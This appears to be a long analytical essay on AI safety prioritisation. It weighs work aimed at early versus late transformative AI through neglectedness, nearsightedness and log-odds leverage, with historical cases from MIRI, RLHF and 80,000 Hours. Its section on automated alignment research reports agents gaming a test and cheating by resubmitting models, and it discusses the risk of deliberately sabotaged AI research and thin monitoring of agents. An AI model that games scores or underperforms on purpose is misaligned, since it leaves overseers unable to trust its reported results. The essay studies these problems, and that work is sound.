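A funding collapse now would reduce the work done in both scenarios, so it would change the ratio between them less than a collapse after 2030 would. The field survived one such shock when FTX's money vanished in late 2022, and McAleese's count of technical staff still doubled between 2022 and 2025.

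Cotton-Barratt feared a loss of credibility if predictions of early arrival proved wrong, which would reduce only the work done for late arrival. Forethought recognises that the movement could fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources, and suggests assuming a lower growth rate to allow for these risks. A lower rate understates their effect on the value of work, because an extra person is worth most if nearly everybody else has left. With a one in five chance of the decline in the last row and otherwise steady growth, the average ratio is 6.4, but the ratio that matters for marginal value is 5.1.

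The ratio could also be higher, since the calculation assumes that governments and other institutions expand their work no faster than the rest of the field.

### What AI systems can already do

A count of people also leaves out AI labour, which AI companies now use heavily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it classed 26% of its AI R&D as led by its model Claude, up from under 1% in February.

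These figures cover all AI research, most of which makes models more capable. They also measure time, and an agent may get much less done in a day than a researcher or, for some tasks, much more. Experiments give a better idea of which safety research AI systems can do.

#### Problems with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on a problem that resembles human supervision of smarter AI. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

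Their best method worked less well elsewhere. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and it gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. Some agents also gamed the test, for instance by having the strong model pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem. Anthropic acknowledged in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the experiment, that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation.

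Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the method to ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user, and obedience to harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then proposed a way of training a small open model.
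2. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. An evaluator scored the result on three to five tests of the fault and threw out methods that made the model less capable.
5. The agent posted the result and started again.

The leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a test that no agent had seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all persisted in longer simulated conversations.

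For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these faults proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven of them, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

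In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on a test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Outside safety research, *Athanor* (2026) reports that four agents raised a small language model's score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours, for about $12,000. The developer's own finished version of the model scored 66.5. Research of this kind is now cheap when a program can score the results.

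#### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

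They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents' judgement was poor. They dropped good ideas after small, weak tests, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agent added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

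Twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance of an acceptable paper beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, since nearly all expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

This experiment covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But Kirgis and colleagues used the same model as Chen and colleagues, so their results probably differ more because of the task than the model. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

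Newer models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares models on 70 tasks from real scientific work, such as analysing data and running simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Because these tasks have checkable answers, the improvement is only weak evidence of better judgement.

An earlier comparison looks more favourable to AI. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by the best agent averaged 5.45 on an automated review score, between 5.34 for rejected human papers and 5.59 for accepted ones. But the score barely separates accepted from rejected papers, so it can't show much about quality. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one of their three outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected.

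The newest of these experiments, from 30 October, concerns the choice of what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent at Meta design tests for other research agents. A good test was valid and hard. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98 on the test that the agent designed alone. On tests of whether authors had answered their reviewers' objections, it scored 83 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence aim, and 66 when a person had written a detailed specification and picked the source material. The 98 comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results suggest that people add most when they are specific.

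#### Errors that nobody notices

Safety research has few good metrics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field depends on judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour after release. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model will also share mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later experience exposes such errors, but in safety research that experience could be the release of a misaligned AI.

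Human oversight of AI labour is already thin. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that its staff read about 50 of them.

### If late arrival brings more AI labour

Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives late. One reason is that anything that makes AI improvements harder or slower to achieve would delay both the arrival of transformative AI and the progress after it. People might then have a long time to use human-level AI for safety work while it remained under human control. They could run as many equally skilled copies as they could pay for, without having to recruit anyone. If AI came by 2027, there would be little time for this. The late scenario would then receive far more work in total, and the early one would be even more neglected than the headcount suggests.

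Suppose, for illustration, that in the field that grows at 20% a year, AI systems do ten times as much safety work as the human staff at that time during the period just before transformative AI arrives. If this period lasts one month when transformative AI arrives early and a year when it arrives late, the ratio of total work rises from 7.4 to 19. If it lasts a year in both cases, the ratio stays at 7.4.

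The argument therefore depends on how much longer the useful period is if transformative AI arrives late. Companies already use more agent time than human time, perhaps years before transformative AI, so one month looks too short an estimate of that period, even for early arrival. But four years of today's agents may be worth less than one year of systems that can choose good questions, and when work must be done in sequence, many copies cannot finish it much sooner than a few.

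The companies also decide what their agents work on. In a race, they may put most of the extra labour into capabilities, whether transformative AI comes early or late.

The more basic objection is that AI labour lowers the value of an extra person only where it can replace that person. AI agents can search for a training method that reduces flattery, so a person who starts that search today adds little to what the agents will do anyway. Agents are much worse at deciding which test would reveal a new fault, and each good test gives them more to do. Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If so, abundant AI labour could make people who design evaluations more valuable, and evaluation design for early arrival would be no more neglected than the headcount implies.

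In the earlier formula for dividing labour, AI labour increases K, the work still to come before late arrival, but it may lower s, the fraction of that work that can replace what people leave undone now. The evidence so far suggests that s is high for problems whose solutions can be scored and low for open questions. This is a reason to postpone the late-arrival problems that can be scored and to keep some people on the open ones.

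### If AI systems can finish slow research

Vladimir Nesov reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argued that research that would take people decades is worth doing even if AI arrives in three years, because AI systems might take it over and finish it quickly. An unfinished research agenda would give them questions to pursue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Nesov had in mind agent foundations and decision theory in particular, and his argument holds even for someone who gives late arrival hardly any probability.

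This corresponds to a high u in the earlier formula for work that carries over, where u is the relative usefulness of late-targeted work if AI comes early. With Ord's probability ratio of 0.4, a relevance ratio of 1.5 and a labour ratio of 6, direct work on early arrival is worth 3.6 times as much as late-targeted work before counting any value that carries over. If half the value of the early-targeted work carries over when AI comes late, it is worth 3.0 times as much at a u of 0.1 and 1.5 times as much at a u of 0.5. Late-targeted work is worth more only if u is above about 0.86.

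One reader accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but thought that early arrival would cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten, which would put u near 0.1. He also worried that a mistaken agenda could mislead AI systems, and that researchers who already enjoy slow theoretical work have an obvious motive to believe the argument.

Other readers asked who would set the AI systems to work. One thought that company leaders would have to approve of an agenda before their agents pursued it, so researchers should try to make their ideas credible now. Another replied that outsiders could use public models, because no company stays far ahead for long. A third pointed out that the companies control most of the computing power and might keep it for themselves once AI research speeds up. Later developments give this last view some support. Pistillo and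 colleagues describe the agents inside companies as the real frontier of AI capabilities, and outsiders can't direct those agents.

Research done by AI may also be hard to trust, because a misaligned system might do it badly on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies even to a system with no hidden aims. It is especially strong for agent foundations, where no experiment can distinguish a sound theory from one that is merely persuasive.

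The experiments bear on Nesov's claim in different ways:

- Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different starting point helped a lot, even when it was vague, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas.
- Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well.
- In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a one-sentence aim helped a little and a detailed specification helped a great deal.

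Chen's agents had a score to guide them, which may be why they didn't need a human's idea. Nesov is concerned with research that has no score. Li's result is the closest evidence on that kind of research, although designing a test is a much smaller task than completing a theory of agency. The result suggests that an unfinished agenda would help an AI system only if the researchers who wrote it had worked out in some detail what to study and how to recognise progress. Otherwise, agents like those in Kirgis's study might abandon it after the first failed experiment.

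His argument also covers only research. An AI system might finish a proof that someone began in 2026, but it can't turn an undergraduate into an experienced official by 2030 or give a new organisation the trust that takes ten years to build. Based on the argument, one reader suggested that people who do choose slow research should leave the heavy engineering until AI makes it easy, and prepare to supervise large numbers of agents. Both suggestions fit what Kirgis and colleagues found: the agents needed almost no help with the engineering but a great deal with deciding what was worth doing.

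## What became of work begun years ahead

Ord guessed in 2014 that specific research done decades early might lose more than 90% of its value, and that money, skills and influence would lose much less. He and others also claim that long projects are sometimes enormously valuable. Enough time has passed to check these claims against a few real projects.

### Theory for machines of unknown design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, made agent foundations its main subject in 2013 and published an agenda for it in December 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what research would be useful if smarter-than-human AI was decades away and nobody knew how it would be built. They chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, so that the answers would be useful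 whether such systems took ten years or a hundred.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an agent that reasons about a world that it is part of. They also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning how to reason about consequences of one's beliefs that would take too long to work out.

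Developers build the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then on feedback and practice tasks. Nobody derived these systems from a theory of ideal reasoning, and the mathematics of agent foundations seems to have done little so far to make them safer.

Other parts of the agenda proved useful. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, the first on corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were publishing on the same problem within about three years, and the term is still in use. Soares and Fallenstein also warned about systems that learn human values from labelled examples. A system shown many happy people might learn to value human-shaped things that imitate happiness, because the examples don't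 distinguish these from happy people. Chat assistants trained on human ratings later developed a milder fault of this kind, learning to flatter their users.

After twelve years, the concepts and warnings have been more useful than the theorems. This could change if AI systems finish the theory, as Nesov hopes. Soares and Fallenstein accepted from the start that their work might prove irrelevant, but thought it riskier to make no preparations.

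### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the system was then trained to get high scores from that model. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

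Christiano thought developers might build very advanced AI with existing machine-learning methods, so he wanted safety techniques that worked with those methods. So far he has been right about the methods. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," which he co-wrote in 2017, described one such technique, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, used it to train them to follow instructions in early 2022, and released ChatGPT that November, about five and a half years after the paper. ChatGPT gained millions of users, and other leading developers adopted the technique or close variants of it.

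This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that early technical work turns out not to apply to later systems. It is less clearly a success for safety. The technique made language models much easier to sell, and some critics think it sped up the race to build more powerful ones. Nobody yet knows how well it will work on systems whose behaviour people can't judge.

The technique also built on existing technology instead of looking for problems common to all advanced AI, as MIRI had. Christiano and his colleagues could test it on the systems of 2017 and learn quickly whether it worked, while Soares and Fallenstein had no system to test their ideas on. Building on existing technology has worked better, but only because neural networks lasted. If something else had replaced them around 2020, MIRI's approach might have proved more useful. Somebody preparing for 2045 faces the same choice,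 with more time for the technology to change.

### Research that stopped early

In 2017 MIRI turned most of its effort to new research that it largely kept private. Nate Soares, then its executive director, hoped to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the research.

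The project is a partial example of long-term work overtaken by events. It lasted less than four years, during which language models trained by gradient descent improved rapidly. But Soares did not know whether it failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, so more time might not have helped. His verdict covers only the research begun in 2017, and MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

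A second MIRI agenda, from 2016, dealt with advanced machine-learning systems and so came closer to the technology that arrived. MIRI planned to pursue several approaches at once, partly in case some problems proved unsolvable. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled the agenda when two researchers left. If so, the work depended on those two people and could not continue without them, despite a good guess about future technology.

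According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, then on agent foundations, then on the research it began in 2017. Each main strategy lasted about three to seven years, so an organisation that starts preparing for 2045 now should expect to change its plan several times.

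### Ord's three examples of long projects

Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to help people in the poorest countries. By 2026 it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates in *Broad timelines* that its members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. That is plausible if most members give on a similar scale and would not have done so otherwise, but it is hard to check what they would have given otherwise. The project also did not depend on a forecast about AI. Members could do good from the first year, so it would have been worth something even if a catastrophe had cut it short.

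When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by it. A decade later the field had hundreds of practitioners, and many governments wanted their help. McAleese's count of about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy is consistent with this. Governments became much more interested after ChatGPT appeared, about six or seven years after Dafoe began. They would probably have hired advisers anyway, but because he started early, some people had already spent years on the subject. Those people could apply their knowledge of institutions and regulation to language models without having predicted them, which supports Ord's view that general skills lose less value than specific research.

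Ord nearly decided against writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI might come too soon. The book appeared in 2020, and he often meets people working on the largest risks who tell him that it inspired them. This is some evidence of influence, although readers who were not inspired have less reason to approach him.

After *The Precipice*, Ord thought there was no time for another book. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates that a book takes five years from start to effect, so one begun in 2020 would have had its effect by about 2025. People seldom notice what is lost by expecting AI too soon, because they can't observe the effect an unwritten book would have had.

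### Whether to start a new book

Ord allows five years for a new book to have real impact, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless when AI comes first and otherwise keeps its full value V, its expected value is

0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8V

The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of the book's value. This calculation overstates the book's value because it assumes that all the benefit arrives in year five. If the benefit instead arrives evenly over the following ten years, the book keeps about 60% of its value. This is because, on Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 80% after five years to 50% after twelve, and more slowly after that.

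The alternative matters as well. Ord notes that neglectedness gives direct work on AI safety an extra multiplier now, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within five years, and let m be how many times as useful a quick project is if AI does arrive in that time. For the book to be the better choice, its value when it is in time must exceed the quick project's ordinary value by a factor of

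1 + m × p ÷ (1 − p)

The next table gives this factor for m = 1 (no extra multiplier) and m = 6 (the ratio of total work estimated in the previous section). These are new calculations using Ord's simple version, in which the book takes effect in year five.

| Chance of AI within five years | Share of the book's value left | Advantage needed if m = 1 | Advantage needed if m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
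| 10% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 20% (Ord) | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 48% (about Kokotajlo's forecast of spring 2026) | 52% | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.3 | 15 |

On Ord's forecast, a good author with only ordinary alternatives should probably write the book. For someone who sees a 70% chance of transformative AI arriving within five years, writing it would make sense only if the book were exceptional or the alternatives were very poor.

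Ord also guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His reason is that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. That advantage would exceed the 2.5 in the table, but not always the 6.5. He offers no data on how people's options compare, so "half the time" is a judgement that depends on both his forecast and the options.

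### How two organisations changed course

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research, with the new aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

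In autumn 2023, most MIRI researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean 14.6, with one answer of 52. MIRI gave up research because it thought alignment research needed more time than there was, not because it thought only a year or two remained. It thought a political agreement might provide that time. It called its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

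A dissenting footnote in the update argues that research remained MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. Its author wanted more experiments and technical work on safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from technical research.

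There is little evidence about the results. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team said the organization had looked quiet from outside that year in large part because it was working on the shift. MIRI (2024) reported new teams and enough money for about two years. Governments have not agreed to halt AI development. Calls for a slowdown became much more common in 2026, but that year's security failures and faster progress could explain the increase without any influence from MIRI.

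In 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to focus more on AGI. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, that little work had gone into reducing the risks, and that people could still influence AI before laws and norms settled. The organisation also lacked the staff to cover AI safety well alongside its other subjects. It largely stopped researching careers unrelated to AI and put less effort into building the effective altruism community, while acknowledging that other causes would become more neglected and that the new strategy might not succeed.

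It still went ahead with one slow project, a book version of its career guide, because the text was nearly ready, it had a publisher, and the book would reach more people. Much of the five years that Ord's calculation counts against a book had already passed, which makes finishing one an easier decision than starting one.

When 80,000 Hours first announced its change of strategy, which was mainly a shift from other causes to AI, it called AGI by 2030 plausible. After January 2026 it replaced this with "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept the strategy, which is consistent because the reasons for shifting to AI still apply if AGI arrives in 2033.

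A reader posting as untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to the broader mission if AI investment or progress fell below stated levels. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but its announcement set no such levels. Without them, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the strategy has failed, and the organisation will be tempted to keep extending the date.

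### What the cases imply about nearsightedness

These cases are a poor sample. Ord chose his three examples to show that long projects can succeed, and people who founded a field that failed seldom write about it. The technical failures come mostly from MIRI, which has been unusually open about its disappointments and has held unusual views about which research was worth doing.

The four technical programmes described here are also too few to estimate a success rate from. Only learning from human preferences clearly reached wide use. Even if the four were a random and independent sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 81%. The average benefit is even harder to estimate, because one great success could outweigh many failures.

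Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so nobody can measure the nearsightedness term in Cotton-Barratt's formula. A technique that helped train chatbots in 2022 could fail on much more capable systems, and a neglected theorem could turn out to matter.

The cases show that direct research done years ahead sometimes keeps some of its value, but researchers can't assume that most of it will survive a change in technology or in their own plans. For direct research aimed at late arrival, a reasonable estimate is that it keeps between 10% and 70% of its value. The cases are consistent with both figures but don't establish either. The lower figure is Ord's guess from 2014, and the upper one comes from applying the slow rate of decay in Cook and Corlouer's model over twelve years.

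If research aimed at early arrival keeps all its value, this range puts the relevance ratio between 1.4 and 10, compared with the median of 1.5 that Cotton-Barratt collected. With six times as much total work on late arrival and Ord's probability ratio of 0.4, direct research on early arrival is worth 3.4 to 24 times as much as direct research on late arrival. With a probability ratio of 0.14, it is worth 1.2 to 8.4 times as much. The uncertainty about nearsightedness therefore greatly affects the size of the advantage for early arrival but does not reverse it.

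The few successes in field-building suggest a much smaller loss, perhaps close to none where people learn skills that apply to different kinds of AI. That is a reason to prefer training people over specific research when preparing for late arrival, provided they have time to finish training and somebody keeps the organisation going.

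## Judgements about where effort changes most

So far, estimates of how much one more unit of work achieves (c in the basic equation) have mostly been based on how many other people will work on the same problem. But c can differ between two scenarios with the same number of workers, because people may understand one scenario better, have more influence in it, or face a danger there that is easier to reduce. Nobody has measured these differences, so the evidence consists of informed people's opinions and the reasons they give for them.

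### Planning for a world like today's

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many points in *Broad timelines*, but replied that most people, or at least enough to supply most of the field's talent, should focus on early arrival. Besides citing neglectedness, he argued that plans for early arrival can fit the world more closely because less will have changed by then. He also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, so most kinds of work can make more difference in that case, and that people think better about close, concrete problems.

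tlevin spells out the argument about fit. If AI comes soon, we probably know which countries and companies will build it, roughly which techniques they will use, and who will be in government. Somebody who wants AI companies to monitor their agents in 2028 can name the few companies that matter and test a monitor on similar agents today. Somebody with the same aim for 2040 has to guess all of this. The record of past research gives the argument some support, since learning from human preferences, which Christiano's team could test on the systems of 2017, spread much further than agent foundations did.

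However, the advantage of early arrival being easier to predict is the converse of nearsightedness, which the relevance ratio in Cotton-Barratt's model already takes into account. Anyone who multiplies by that ratio and then adds a bonus for predictability counts the same thing twice.

Influence over AI developers is a separate advantage. Forethought points out that many people in AI safety work at or with the leading companies, so the companies may well adopt the methods these people develop. MacAskill and Taylor expect this influence to decline because more people will compete for the companies' attention and a government may take over the leading project. Government decision-makers would probably be harder to reach, even after years of building political contacts. The present community will have even less influence if the leading developers are Chinese.

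One reader of *Broad timelines* thought that employees of AI companies have no influence, because the companies exist to build AGI and can't choose to go slower. The training pauses of 2026 show that companies can at least stop for a few weeks. But they paused after security failures, and it isn't clear how much their employees' arguments contributed.

Greenblatt's point about concrete problems is the hardest to assess. He expects people who plan for early arrival to work more in "near mode", thinking practically about specific things instead of abstractly about distant ones, and to avoid some biases as a result. He gave no evidence for this, and even if a close deadline helps people think about the problem, it may make them worse at planning their own careers. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, a short career-advice essay, describes newcomers who become convinced that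 AI is coming soon and will probably be disastrous, then drop everything to join projects aimed at early arrival, although many lack the skills to add much.

Another reader objected that Anthropic and other companies use the same reasoning to justify building AI. The companies say AI may come soon, so careful people should be at the forefront, and then they advance it. If so, some work described as preparation for early arrival makes early arrival more likely. This is a good objection to joining a team that makes models more capable, or to funding one for the sake of safety. It has little force against an outside group that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

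### What may become easier with time

Delaney lists several reasons to expect work aimed at late arrival to achieve more. For example, many people in AI safety are still junior and will be more senior and influential if transformative AI arrives later.

Whether this favours late arrival depends on whether a person improves faster than the field grows. With logarithmic returns, the value of a year's work is its quality divided by the total work on the problem. If the field grows at 20% a year, compounded continuously as in the earlier estimates, that total rises about 7.4 times in a decade. A student who becomes ten times as effective in that time would contribute about a third more per year at the end of the decade than at the start. An experienced researcher who only doubles in effectiveness would contribute about a quarter as much per year as at the start. The argument from seniority therefore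 holds for people near the beginning of a career, who may go from contributing almost nothing to leading a team, but not for most people who already lead one.

Politics may also become more favourable. Delaney suggests that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI for safety should put more weight on later dates. But the president's term ends in January 2029, about two years before the end of the early period used here, so this is a reason to favour 2030 over 2028 as well as late arrival over early. It also assumes that the next administration will be more willing to regulate, which nobody can know.

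Ord gives a broader reason to expect political change. By 2035, increasingly powerful AI may have pushed unemployment above 10%, and the public may feel strongly enough about AI to support laws that would have no chance today. But people who warn about AI may have lost credibility by then because the transformation they predicted had not come.

He concludes that people who take later dates seriously should be more open to plans that could not work in the world as it is, and less ready to compromise their values to please the people who now run companies and governments. He also thinks they should avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late, and spend less time following news about which company is ahead. Someone preparing for 2028 might do the opposite on several of these points, so the choice of scenario affects how people behave as well as which project they pick.

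A longer wait leaves more time for a war, a pandemic or the collapse of the movement to ruin a plan. If that happens at the 2% a year that Cook and Corlouer assumed, a plan loses about 18% of its value over ten more years. That is much less than the likely effect of neglectedness or nearsightedness.

Delaney's list also shows how quickly such judgements become outdated. He gave early arrival extra weight because the world was not taking it very seriously, which gave the few who did an outsized influence. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly supported slowing down. The people who first worried about early arrival may still know more about it than others, but people in power now hear about it from others too.

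### Where the danger is and where success is likely

Two of Delaney's arguments favour opposite priorities, depending on how likely someone thinks disaster is. "Firefighting" is for people who think AI takeover is unlikely. For them, most of the remaining danger comes from unusually early arrival, so they should work on preventing disaster in that case. "Playing to your outs" is for people who think disaster is very likely. The phrase comes from card games, where a losing player plays as if the one card that could save the hand will come. Humanity's best chance may be late arrival, so these people should invest in that scenario.

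The invented probabilities from the start, 25% for early arrival and 50% for late, can illustrate both arguments. An optimist might give humanity a 70% chance of avoiding takeover if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. The probability of early arrival and takeover is then 7.5% (0.25 × 30%), compared with 2.5% for late arrival and takeover, so early arrival accounts for three quarters of the takeover risk. A pessimist might put the chances of avoiding takeover at 10% and 50%. The probability that AI comes early and humanity avoids takeover is then 2.5%, compared with 25% for late arrival, so late arrival accounts for ten elevenths of the total chance of success.

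But neither count measures how much work can change the outcome, because some disasters would happen whatever anyone did and some successes would happen without help. Comparing the scenarios requires knowing how much a given effort would change the chance of success from its current level.

#### The effect of equal progress

Let P be the chance of success in a scenario. The odds of success are P ÷ (1 − P), so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Suppose that a unit of work always multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever they were before. It then adds a fixed amount, d, to their logarithm, the log-odds:

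ln[P ÷ (1 − P)]

For a small d, the chance of success rises by approximately

d × P × (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and falls to about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. Work therefore achieves most where the outcome is most uncertain. The value of work depends on both factors, but firefighting accounts only for 1 − P and playing to your outs only for P.

The next table applies this to four views of the risk. In each, the odds of success are eight or nine times as high if AI comes late. The last column also includes the other factors from earlier sections, whose product is 3.6 (Ord's probability ratio of 0.4, Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio of 1.5 and the labour ratio of 6). Values above 1 favour weighting work toward early arrival.

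| Chance of success, early and late | P(1 − P), early | P(1 − P), late | Early ÷ late | With the other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 8% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 70% and 95% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 16 |

Greenblatt's claim that riskier scenarios offer more leverage holds for optimists but not for pessimists. He acknowledged that it depends on his own view of the risk. If the scenarios differ only in how dangerous they are, and late arrival multiplies the odds of success by nine, early arrival offers more leverage only when its chance of success is above 25%.

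The last column is a new calculation, which also assumes that the log-odds of success rise in proportion to the logarithm of total work. An extra unit of work then adds less to the log-odds of a problem that has already received a lot of work, so neglectedness and P(1 − P) can be multiplied together. On these figures, early arrival stays ahead until its chance of success falls to about 7%. The bell-curve model of difficulty, which used Cotton-Barratt's own medians, gave a similar threshold of about 5%. Somebody can therefore favour working on early arrival even if they think success in that case is unlikely, but late arrival is the better choice if they think it is nearly hopeless.

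The reasoning so far assumes that early arrival is more dangerous. Forethought agrees, because there will have been less time for safety work and general scientific progress, and takeoff will probably be faster. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones, and these plans are less likely to work if each generation is far more capable than the last. On the other hand, today's models learn from human writing and so start with a good understanding of human values. If AI comes late, developers may build it by a different method, such as training a system from scratch to win strategy games, and its goals may be much harder to shape. Anyone who found this decisive would have to swap the chances of success in the table, and the optimist would then see more leverage in late arrival. MacAskill and Taylor did not, and concluded that the risk is quite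 likely lower if AI comes later.

#### Doubt about the problem and doubt about the outcome

Extra safety work can have little value even when the chance of success is 50%. Someone might think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success, or very hard, with a 5% chance. The overall chance P is 50%, which would suggest the maximum leverage, P(1 − P), of 0.25. But leverage is only about 0.05 in either case, so its average is also about 0.05. Most of this person's uncertainty is about how hard the problem is, which extra safety work doesn't change.

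The same is true of less extreme views. P(1 − P) calculated from an overall chance is an upper limit on leverage, and doubt about how hard the problem is puts the actual leverage below that limit. Surveys usually collect only the overall chance, so they cannot show how much leverage respondents think there is.

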